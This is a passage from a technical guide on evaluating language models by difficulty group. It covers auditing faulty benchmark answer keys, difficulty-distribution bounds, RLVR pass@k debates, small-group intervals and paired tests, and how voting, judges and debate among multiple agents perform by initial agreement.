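The original rule accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so it rejected "Kelly Osbourne" when the reference was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Under this rule, three of the four agents did worse when they were consistent, as if they were confidently repeating the same mistake.

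The second rule measures shared words with the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. For "Kelly Osbourne" these shares are 2/2 and 2/3, so the F1 score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.5. Under this rule, all four agents did better when they were consistent.

Agents were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and the original rule marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words, and about 70% were real mistakes. Repeated mistakes were therefore common, but they didn't make consistent behaviour less accurate than inconsistent behaviour. The strict rule probably lowered consistent agents' scores more because they tended to repeat the same wording, and so lost credit on every run.

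These results need caution under either rule. Each agent had only 9 to 20 consistent questions in the hard group, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. One person decided which answers were really wrong. The word-overlap rule can be too generous, since it would accept a different person who shares the names "Kelly Lee" but has another surname. Mehta also kept the same 36 questions after changing the rule, although some may have counted as hard only because the first rule rejected correct answers.

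### When universal failures are sound

In some benchmarks, the problems that every model fails prove to be sound when inspected. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) presents RepoRef, a benchmark built from 400 excerpts of software developers' chats. Each excerpt refers indirectly to an item on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as a bug report, and an agent has to find that exact item with a limited number of search calls. The best agent succeeded 67.0% of the time, and every agent failed on 74 problems (18.5%).

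Fuchs and colleagues inspected 50 of the 74 problems that no agent had solved, and in every case the available evidence supported the intended answer. If three of the 74 had been faulty, a random sample of 50 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of them. However, the inspectors knew the intended answers, and confirming a given answer is easier than finding it independently.

The result is clean largely because of how Fuchs and colleagues made the benchmark. They replaced direct links in the original messages with indirect mentions, so the answer key records what the developer meant. They then used a language model to discard conversations that had too little evidence or in which another item fitted as well as the right one. This check and the previous one cut about 2,600 candidates to 2,000 before the final selection. Scoring was also simple, because an answer had to match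 one exact web address.

A valid problem may still go unsolved because the test limits the number of search calls. On a subset of 280 problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 23.2% with one search call and 73.9% with 16. The main experiment allowed ten, so models might solve some of the 74 problems that every model failed if they were allowed more calls.

Land and Bikel found the opposite in their 20,986 questions. They tested 114 models, of which 108 generate text and six only score answers. All 108 missed the same 27 questions. Land and Bikel judged that 22 of these had the wrong label and that the other five were matters of taste. One asked which of two answers to "How do you make escargot?" was better, and the label marked a one-sentence summary as better than a full recipe.

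The number of models tested and the number of possible answers probably explain much of the contrast. Nearly all of the 27 questions offered only two answers, so it is very unlikely that all 108 models would choose the wrong one if the label were right. RepoRef tested nine agents, which had to find one item in a whole software project, so it is not surprising that all nine failed. When every model fails a problem, this is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault in the problem if many models were tested and there were few possible answers.

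### Choosing which problems to inspect first

Counting how many of the strongest models miss a question is a better way to find wrong labels than counting failures across all models. When Land and Bikel ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models missed them, 91.5% of the first 200 had wrong labels, leaving aside matters of taste. Ranking by the failures of all models gave 73.5%.

Their own method did slightly better, at 95.0%. For each question, it fits one curve in which stronger models do better and another in which they do worse, and flags the question if the second fits better. Low discrimination is a related warning sign. The two-curve method needs a large panel of models. With only seven, 71% of the first 100 questions had wrong labels, compared with 75% for a simple count of failures. These percentages are approximate because they rely on GPT-5.4 to identify the wrong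 labels.

A flag alone does not justify changing a label. Land and Bikel's method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose expert-written answer keys Land and Bikel assumed to be right. On those six, weak models guessed and strong models chose the same plausible wrong option, and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern in a table of responses.

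Checking only the questions that models fail also misses some faulty ones. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models, describes an audit of every question that at least one strong model got wrong. The developers removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%), but the audit could not detect a faulty question if every strong model's answer matched the answer key.

A model that matches many wrong answer keys may have seen the benchmark, or data derived from it, in training. Land and Bikel found that the answer-scoring model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. If only one model solves a problem, the evaluator should therefore check the answer key before treating the success as a sign of unusual ability.

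### An inspection procedure

1. Inspect every universal failure if there are fewer than about 100, and otherwise a random sample of at least 50. Mix in some easy problems for comparison, and don't tell the inspectors which group a problem comes from.
2. Ask a specialist to solve each problem using only what the models received, without seeing the key or the models' answers. If there is no single answer, the specialist should record whether information is missing or the wording is ambiguous.
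3. Compare the specialist's answer with the key, and trace the key to its source. Land and Bikel found a calculus question with a key of 198.7 metres, although the original problem's answer was 209.1. The error had entered in MMLU-Pro, and a later benchmark had copied it.
4. Check whether the models share one wrong answer. All 17 models chose the same wrong option on 41 of the 188 universal failures in FinExam-10K. Such agreement can come from a wrong key or from a tempting mistake, and the specialist's solution should show which. Scattered answers are more typical of missing information or real difficulty.
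5. Correct the keys, and restore missing material where possible. Rerun the models on every problem whose text has changed. If the scoring rule changes, apply it to all the answers in the benchmark, including those already marked right.
6. Recount the correct answers and sort the problems again. A corrected key can move a problem from a count of zero to a count of 17 out of 17, and so from the hard group to the easy one.
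7. Publish the number of faults of each kind, together with group sizes and accuracies before and after the corrections.

An evaluator who deletes problems should also report the original scores on the remaining problems. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 left after Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty ones. If the model had earned no credit on those 86, deleting them would have raised its score to about 82% even with the same answers.

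Deletion can also favour the model whose failures the inspectors checked. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the deletions, almost level with GPT-5.6-Sol, and 75.7% afterwards, three points behind. The physicists had checked only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, so faulty questions that only Fable 5 failed would have stayed in the set.

For CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every question, whether or not a model had solved it. They repaired 29 and deleted one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2% and Fable 5's from 53.5% to 85.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0.

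## Comparing models group by group

An evaluator can read the results group by group when the problems are sound and the groups don't depend on the models being compared. The table below gives invented results for a model and two retrained versions of it on 200 problems.

| Group | Problems | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Medium | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
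| Hard | 30 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| **Aggregate accuracy** | 200 | 63.5% | 69.5% | 63.5% |

A group's contribution to the change in the aggregate score is the change in the group's score multiplied by its share of the problems. Version 1 gains 10 points on 60% of the benchmark, which accounts for its whole six-point improvement. It does no better on hard problems, so someone who needs help with those has no reason to switch to it.

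Version 2 has the same overall score as the original, but it solves six more easy problems and six fewer hard ones, so it no longer solves any hard problem. The overall score doesn't show this loss, just as it didn't show that the two systems that both scored 78.5% had different weaknesses.

A group's accuracy is an average too. Each of the three models solves 25 medium problems, but not necessarily the same 25, so the evaluator should also count how many problems in each group a new version solves that the old one didn't, and how many it no longer solves.

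### A score as an average over difficulty

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, by Sun, Yu and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of how a benchmark's mix of problems affects comparisons. It places every problem on a scale from 0 (the easiest in the benchmark) to 1 (the hardest). If s(z) is a model's chance of solving a problem of difficulty z, its expected score on n problems is

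score = (1/n) × Σ s(zᵢ)

Let Δ(z) be one model's lead over another at difficulty z. Its lead on the whole benchmark is the average of Δ over the problems, so it depends on how difficult the problems are as well as on the models.

A user may care about a different mix of difficulties, called the target. The distance W between the two mixes is the average distance that problems would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other (statisticians call it the 1-Wasserstein distance). Let L be the fastest rate at which Δ changes along the scale. Moving a problem by a distance d changes Δ by at most L × d, so

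|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target| ≤ L × W

If the lead on the target is larger than L × W, the benchmark must put the two models in the right order.

Suppose one model's lead grows steadily from 0 on the easiest problems to 30 points on the hardest. It leads by 15 points on an evenly spread target. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has a W of 0.164 from an even spread, so it could shift the lead by at most 30 × 0.164, or 4.9 points. But if the same 30-point rise happened within a tenth of the scale, L would be 300 and the limit would be 49 points, which rules out very little. Nobody knows L in advance, and estimates from small groups are noisy, so the theorem is more useful for explaining distortion than for measuring it.

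The bound applies to expected scores. To account for chance with k runs on each of n problems, Sun and colleagues add √(2 ln(2/δ) / (nk)), and the wider bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For 30 problems with 32 runs each and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 8.8 points.

Like the correct-answer count, the difficulty scale can't show that two models are good at different types of problem.

When a user has no target difficulty, Sun and colleagues recommend spreading problems evenly across the difficulty scale. They prove that if only the average lead over the whole scale is known, an even spread always preserves that average, while any other mix could shrink it. But whether a spread is even depends on the scale. Theirs uses Rasch difficulties rather than solve rates, and adding one extremely hard problem would push all the others closer together.

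### What the survey of 25 benchmarks found

Sun and colleagues estimated problem difficulties for 25 benchmarks, using 12 models for 21 of them and published results for the four that test agents. Ten benchmarks had a W of at least 0.10, meaning that their problems would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale on average to be evenly spread. ScienceQA was the least even at 0.178, and CORE-Bench Hard the most even at 0.036. Uncertainty about the difficulties gives W a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.020, so the true value for a benchmark such as the five-object version of BIG-Bench Hard's logical deduction task, at 0.099, could be above or below 0.10. An uneven spread is not a fault if the benchmark's mix of difficulties matches its intended use.

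Evening out the mix of problems in a benchmark can change how it ranks models. Sun and colleagues removed problems from the crowded parts of eight mathematics benchmarks and compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 when the same number of problems were removed at random. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The correlation did not change for three of the eight benchmarks.

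### Improvements that fall into a gap

A benchmark can also have stretches of the difficulty scale with no problems at all. If a model improves only within such a stretch, its expected score stays the same. Sun and colleagues prove that the widest gap, G, sets a limit on what a test can detect:

- If the improvement covers a range no wider than G, it may lie entirely inside the gap. In that worst case, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects it 5% of the time, however many runs the evaluator makes.
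- If the range is wider than G, it must contain at least one problem. With enough runs, the chance of detecting the improvement approaches 100%.

Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a G of at least 0.10. The largest was 0.217, for AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Six of the eight have 50 problems or fewer, and small benchmarks have wide gaps even when nothing is wrong with them. If 30 problems fell at random along the scale, the widest gap would average about 0.14. AIME 2026 has 30 problems and a G of 0.119, slightly below that average.

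HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is more surprising, with a G of 0.165. But 12 models each made four attempts at every problem, so a problem's total of correct attempts can only range from 0 to 48. The Rasch model gives problems with equal totals the same difficulty, so the 164 problems have at most 49 different difficulties. More attempts might fill part of the gap without any new problems.

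Sun and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap in a benchmark's range of difficulty helps it detect improvement. They used a language model to rewrite existing problems until one had the missing difficulty, and human experts checked the result. They then trained three models to improve on problems of about that difficulty, using a gap in one of three AIME competitions. None of the models made a statistically significant gain on the original 30 problems, but all three gains became significant when one new problem was added.

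The reported gains imply that success on the added problem rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, so nearly all of the evidence comes from one problem per competition. That evidence shows that the test can detect a change on that problem, but not that the model improved on other problems of similar difficulty.

### Opposite trends that cancelled out

Around 2022, researchers noticed that accuracy on some benchmarks stayed flat as models grew and then rose sharply, a pattern they called emergence. Wu and Lo (2024) offered an explanation in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They ran 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and split the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, instead of marking it right or wrong.

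As models grew, their scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. On the hardest questions, scores fell before they rose. For a while the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed about the same. It jumped once scores were rising in both groups. Five smaller tasks showed similar patterns to varying degrees.

One hard question asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option a probability of 18%, below the 25% of a random guess, and gave a higher probability to an option that would be right without the negation. A slightly better model may give such an option an even higher probability until it learns to handle the negation.

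The grouping method may exaggerate these curves. Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump answered them, then plotted the trends of those same models. If many of the middling models shared the same wrong answers, their errors would largely determine which questions counted as hard, so they would score especially badly on those questions. The smallest models, whose answers are closer to random, would stay nearer to chance. That alone could produce the falling half of a U. Sorting the questions using half of the small models and plotting the other half would test this.

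The cancelling trends did not appear on three tasks where accuracy rises steadily with model size, so the sorting does not produce them automatically. But they depend partly on using a score that reflects how confident a model is. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy instead, the hard groups showed no clear U and mostly stayed low after an initial drop.

### Software tasks that no system solves

Group results are only as reliable as the table they are computed from, as a benchmark of large software tasks illustrates. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of a software project and asked them to make all the changes. Its 48 tasks involve an average of 21 files each. Eighteen models attempted the tasks with each of two scaffolds, for 36 combinations.

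| Combinations that solve the task | Share of tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 31 |
| 1–5 | 15% | 7 |
| 6–10 | 15% | 7 |
| More than 10 | 6% | 3 |

The unsolved tasks combine an average of 14.84 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes), compared with 1.67 for the easiest group. This suggests that a release is hard largely because of the amount of work in it, though the easiest group has only about three tasks.

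These groups don't fit the benchmark's main results. If 31 tasks were never solved by any combination, no combination could have solved more than 17. But in the results table, glm-4p7 solved 39.58% of the tasks with one scaffold, which is 19 tasks. The groups also allow at most 7 × 5 + 7 × 10 + 3 × 36 = 213 successes in total, but the percentages in the results table correspond to about 254 successes. Le and colleagues probably formed the groups from an earlier or smaller set of results, so the true share of unsolved tasks is likely to be below 64%.

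### Higher accuracy with fewer solvable problems

A model's average accuracy can improve while the number of problems it never solves grows. This possibility is central to a debate about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The model before this training is called the base model.

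The measures in this debate come from repeated runs of one model. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 31% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

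*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

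Grouping problems by success rate showed which ones accounted for the change after training. On Minerva, training a smaller model increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number it never solved, and reduced the number with low but non-zero rates. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did increase the number of problems a model could solve.

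Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods of the time made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without giving them new reasoning abilities. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) found something similar for GRPO, a common RLVR method. However, it also found that reinforcement learning could help models solve problems they couldn't solve before in an artificial setting where useful patterns carried over between problems.

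Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that the total number of solvable problems can fall even when a model learns to solve new ones. Some problems that a base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

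Chen and colleagues attribute this to most of the training going to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. When they trained only on problems the model failed to solve in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

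A refined version of that method kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all four benchmarks. It led by 0.2 points on Minerva, less than one problem, and by 10 points on AIME 2025, or three problems out of 30. This is good evidence that training can avoid the losses but weaker evidence that it adds new abilities. The experiments used one training set and models with about 7 billion parameters.

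Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Two sets of 256 runs from the same untrained model would therefore show some problems "gained" and others "lost", and only gains and losses beyond that number count as effects of training.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by the base model's behaviour, so the groups stay fixed during training. It predicts that losses will concentrate among problems that the base model rarely solves, because training may settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a right one. There is little room for losses on problems that the base model never solves.

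Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model can reach previously unsolvable problems by becoming better at steps it already knows. For example, if a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. A table of success rates would show the problem as newly solvable, though the model has only become more reliable at familiar steps.

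The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that RLVR mainly sharpens a base model's existing abilities but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. The later *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sharpening view for arithmetic, finding that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

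### Intervals for small groups

Hard groups are often small, so their accuracies need intervals. The familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails badly for small groups. If a model solves none of ten problems, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval works better:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
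|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 10.8–60.3% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21.9–39.6% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27.2–32.9% |

Le and colleagues report confidence intervals for SWE-EVO. A model that solves 12 of 48 tasks has an interval from 14.9% to 38.8%, so they advise readers to ignore small differences in rank.

These intervals treat the problems as a sample from a larger set of similar problems, so n is the number of problems, even if the model attempts each one many times.

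### Comparing two models on the same problems

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two models on the same problems because they don't account for which problems each model solved. Suppose Model A solves 18 of 40 hard problems and Model B solves 11. Their intervals, 30.7–60.2% and 16.1–42.8%, overlap. The evidence for a real difference depends on how many of the problems both models solved, as these two cases show.

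| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 10 | 4 |
| Only A solves | 8 | 14 |
| Only B solves | 1 | 7 |
| Neither solves | 21 | 15 |
| **Two-sided p-value** | 0.039 | 0.19 |

Only the problems that exactly one of the two models solves show a difference between them. If the models were equally good, either one would be equally likely to be the one that solves each of those problems. The exact version of McNemar's test uses this to calculate how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur by chance. In case 1, A solves 8 of the 9 problems, and a split at least that uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. In case 2, A solves 14 of 21, which is much less unusual.

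With several runs per problem, the evaluator can calculate the difference between the two models' success rates on each problem, then repeatedly swap the models' labels on a random selection of problems, keeping each problem's runs together. The p-value is the share of these repetitions that give an average difference at least as large as the real one.

Sun and colleagues used a different test for their added AIME problems, shuffling individual runs between "before" and "after" within each problem. This tests whether the model changed on these particular problems, so a large change on one problem was enough for a significant result. Swapping whole problems would not give a significant result if only one problem had changed, so it is better for conclusions about problems of that kind in general.

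### Resampling that repeats the grouping

The intervals and tests so far treat the groups as fixed, but some problems would have fallen into different groups with a different panel. Suppose a problem counts as hard if at most three of the nine panel models solve it, and exactly three do. If the evaluator draws nine models at random from the panel, allowing repeats, the problem stays in the hard group in only 65% of draws.

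A bootstrap can include this uncertainty if it repeats the grouping step:

1. Draw a new panel of the same size from the original panel, allowing repeats. If related models tend to fail together, draw whole families.
2. Recount the correct answers and sort all the problems again. If the original thresholds depended on the data, as with groups of equal size, recalculate them.
3. Draw a new set of problems of the same size, again allowing repeats.
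4. Calculate both models' accuracies in each group and the difference between them.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% interval.

The models being compared are never part of the panel. Because draws can repeat panel members, the new counts are more extreme than a fresh panel's would be, so the interval is a rough guide when the panel is small. If the difference changes sign in many draws, the evaluator shouldn't claim that one model is better in that group.

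### Searching many groups for a difference

Comparing five models in pairs takes ten tests, or 30 across three difficulty groups. If all the models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 79%. Splitting the groups further by topic or trying several thresholds makes a false finding more likely.

The simplest protection against false positives is to choose one or two main comparisons before looking at the results. The evaluator can use Holm's method for the other comparisons. With 30 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/30, the next below 0.05/29, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Results that don't pass can still suggest what to test on new problems.

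A statistically significant lead in one group and a non-significant lead in another don't show that the leads differ. If A leads B by 15 points on hard problems and by 8 on medium ones, each with a standard error of 6, only the first lead is significant. But the difference between the leads is 7 points with a standard error of about 8.5, so there is little evidence that A's lead is larger on hard problems. Anyone who claims that a model is better "especially on hard problems" should test that difference directly.

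### What to publish

A report on difficulty groups should include:

- The full response table, with the model version, scaffold, date and number of runs for each row. Readers can then check that the row and column totals agree and regroup the problems themselves.
- The panel, the models excluded from it for each comparison, and the thresholds, with a note on whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results.
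- The number of problems in each group, with every model's accuracy and interval. Problems that no panel model solves should have their own line.
- The aggregate accuracy, and the weights behind any other average.
- For each main comparison, the number of problems that both models solve, that only one solves (for each model separately), and that neither solves.
- The interval from the bootstrap that repeats the grouping.
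- The number of comparisons the evaluator made, including those that found nothing, and any correction for searching.

For a group with fewer than about 20 problems, the evaluator should print the counts next to the percentages, because "two of three" is much harder to misread than "66.7%".

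## Sorting voting and debate results by how many agents start out right

Some systems give the same problem to several agents, then have them vote or debate, or have another model judge their answers. An evaluator can sort the problems by how many agents are right before they see one another's answers. This gives four groups: all agents right, a majority right, a minority right, and none right. If the number of agents is even, problems that exactly half get right need a fifth group.

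The table shows what each method can do in each group. A vote picks the most common answer, and the judge picks one of the agents' answers without writing its own.

| Agents right at first | Vote | Judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Always right | Always right | Agents may abandon the right answer |
| A majority | Always right | May pick a wrong answer | Agents may abandon the right answer |
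| A minority | Wrong if most agents agree on one wrong answer | May pick the right answer | Agents may adopt the right answer |
| None | Always wrong | Always wrong | Agents may find the right answer |

If all the agents are right on 60% of a benchmark and all are wrong on another 15%, a judge that picks one of their answers can do better or worse than a vote only on the remaining 25%. A judge that solves the problems itself can also do better than the vote on the 15% and worse on the 60%.

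### How voting treats easy and hard problems

Suppose five agents each have a 90% chance of solving any problem in one half of a benchmark and a 20% chance in the other half. Their results on a problem are independent, and agents that are wrong all give the same wrong answer. The vote is right if at least three agents are. If each agent succeeds with probability p, that happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

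| | Easier half (p = 0.9) | Harder half (p = 0.2) | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five right | 59.0% | 0.03% | 29.5% |
| Three or four right | 40.1% | 5.8% | 22.9% |
| One or two right | 0.9% | 61.4% | 31.1% |
| None right | 0.001% | 32.8% | 16.4% |
| **Single agent's accuracy** | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| **Vote's accuracy** | 99.1% | 5.8% | 52.5% |

Voting seems slightly harmful across the whole benchmark, lowering accuracy from 55% to 52.5%. But this average combines a 9-point gain on the easier half with a 14-point loss on the harder half.

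Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect of adding votes when there are only two possible answers. Let q be the chance that a single vote is right on a given problem. Going from 2m + 1 votes to 2m + 3 changes the chance of a right result by

C × (q(1 − q))^(m+1) × (2q − 1)

where C is the number of ways to choose m + 1 items from 2m + 1. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. Extra votes therefore help on problems that agents usually get right and hurt on problems that they usually get wrong. In the example, going from three votes to five adds 1.9 points on the easier half and takes away 4.6 on the harder half.

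The gains and losses from adding votes shrink at different speeds, so average accuracy can rise and then fall. In one of Liu's examples, 70% of the problems have a q of 0.9 and 30% have a q of 0.4. Accuracy is 75% with one vote and 78.9% with five, but then declines towards 70% as more votes are added.

The five-agent example also shows why a debate needs a control. Suppose the evaluator sorts the problems by the agents' first answers, then skips the debate and takes a vote among five new agents of the same ability. By luck alone, this second vote would be right on 7% of the problems that one or two of the first agents solved, and wrong on 13% of those that three or four solved. A debate should get more than 7% of the first group right and fewer than 13% of the second group wrong before anyone credits the exchange of arguments.

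### Why the count does not settle the vote

When a problem has more than two possible answers, a minority of agents with the right answer can still win the vote if the other agents split between different wrong answers. The minority-right group therefore includes some problems that a vote can get right, as well as majority-wrong problems, where at least one agent is right but most agree on the same wrong answer, so a vote always fails.

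Liu proves that an agent's chance of being right does not determine the vote's accuracy when there are three or more options. If each agent is right 40% of the time on a question with three options, a vote of three agents is right 35.2% of the time when every wrong agent picks the same option, and 42.4% when the errors are split evenly between the two wrong options. As the number of agents grows, the vote's accuracy tends to 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

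*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives a similar example with 20 stored answers to one question, eight of them right. A vote among nine of these answers, drawn at random, is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong answers agree and 97.8% if they all differ. A response table of ones and zeros would look the same in both cases.

In practice, wrong answers usually differ from one another to some extent. Across 104 model-task combinations, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of a nine-answer vote with how often more than half of the nine answers were right. The vote's accuracy was higher by a median of 5.78 points. An evaluator who estimates a vote's score only from whether each answer was right will therefore tend to underestimate it, and should keep the answers themselves.

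Researchers should also state how they count unusable answers. In one collection of older outputs, 22.6% of the answers were unusable. Counting them as votes for the same wrong answer instead of as abstentions changed the vote's accuracy by up to 49 points.

### Scores that the grouping fixes in advance

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, propose replacing the final vote with a method called AgentAuditor. It merges the agents' reasoning into a tree that branches wherever they disagree. At each fork, a language model compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained this model on problems with known answers so that it would not simply follow the more popular branch.

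The method was tested with three agents, and the problems were sorted by whether the majority was right. The minority-right columns cover problems on which the majority was wrong but one agent was right.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | AMC, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge | 89.60% | 83.33% | 6.70% | 72.73% |
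| Model that solves the problem again | 76.87% | 75.00% | 34.65% | 3.64% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 91.67% | 65.35% | 81.82% |

Any set of agents on any benchmark would get the first row's 100% and 0%, because the evaluator has sorted the problems by whether the vote succeeds. AgentAuditor's 65.35% on GSM8K is therefore not evidence of a 65-point advantage over voting. Only the other three rows contain information about how well a method works.

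Yang and colleagues don't report how many problems are in each group, but the percentages suggest the sizes. The three scores in the majority-right column for AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, match 10, 9 and 11 out of 12. In the minority-right column, 72.73% and 81.82% match 8 and 9 out of 11, so AgentAuditor's lead over the judge may be a single problem. The remaining score, 3.64%, is impossible with 11 problems. The decimal point may be in the wrong place, since 4 out of 11 is 36.4%, or the group may consist of 55 answers from repeated runs, which would fit all three scores.

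The GSM8K scores are consistent with groups of 147 majority-right and 101 minority-right problems, except for the judge's scores, which match neither size. If these sizes are right, AgentAuditor corrected 66 answers that the vote got wrong and got 4 wrong that the vote got right. The model that solved each problem again corrected 35 and got 34 wrong, so although it succeeded on 34.65% of the minority-right group, it gained only one correct answer overall compared with the vote.

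The 147 problems are probably only those on which the agents disagreed, because a vote was right on more than 80% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. AgentAuditor's net gain of 62 answers would raise accuracy on the full test by 4.7 points, which is within the range of 2.9 to 5.5 points that Yang and colleagues report for four kinds of multi-agent system.

### Weighing rescued answers against broken ones

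A common objection to these methods is that rescuing right minorities is worthless if it breaks as many right majorities. Whether it does depends on two rates and the sizes of two groups. For a method that picks among the agents' answers,

change in accuracy = rescue rate × share of problems on which the vote is wrong but some agent is right − break rate × share of problems on which the vote is right

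A debate, or a judge that writes its own answers, can succeed even when no agent was right at first, so the evaluator should count those successes too.

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) raise the objection in *Minority Sentinel*, using data from 1,754 debates. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first answered each question independently, then debated for two rounds. In 686 debates the final vote was two against one, and in 175 of those the minority was right. Voting scored 74.3%, while choosing the right answer whenever at least one agent gave it would have scored 84.3%.

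He and colleagues compared a GPT-4o judge, which read the whole debate, with a small statistical classifier. The classifier used 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position and how much support each side received. Eight were GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments.

| Method | Rescued | Counted as broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
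| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| Always siding with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |

The judge picked the right answer in 40% of the 175 debates where only a minority of agents started out right, and it overturned a correct vote in 18.4% of the other 511 split votes. These groups make up 10.0% and 29.1% of all debates, so the judge changed overall accuracy by 0.40 × 10.0 − 0.184 × 29.1, or about −1.4 points. Because the second group is almost three times as large as the first, the judge would have had to pick the right answer in about 54% of the first group to offset its losses in the second.

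This probably overstates the harm. The 511 include every split in which the minority was wrong, but on a question with several options the majority can be wrong too, and overturning a wrong majority does not lower accuracy. If the majority was already wrong in at least 24 of the 94 answers the judge supposedly broke, the judge did not lower accuracy.

The classifier's gain is probably too high for a different reason. He et al. chose its decision threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then scored. Using a single threshold for all six benchmarks reduced the gain to 1.08 points, and they chose that threshold on the same predictions too.

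They also counted the splits after the debate, when some right minorities may already have given in and others may have won over the majority. The 175 cases therefore can't show how often a minority was right at the start.

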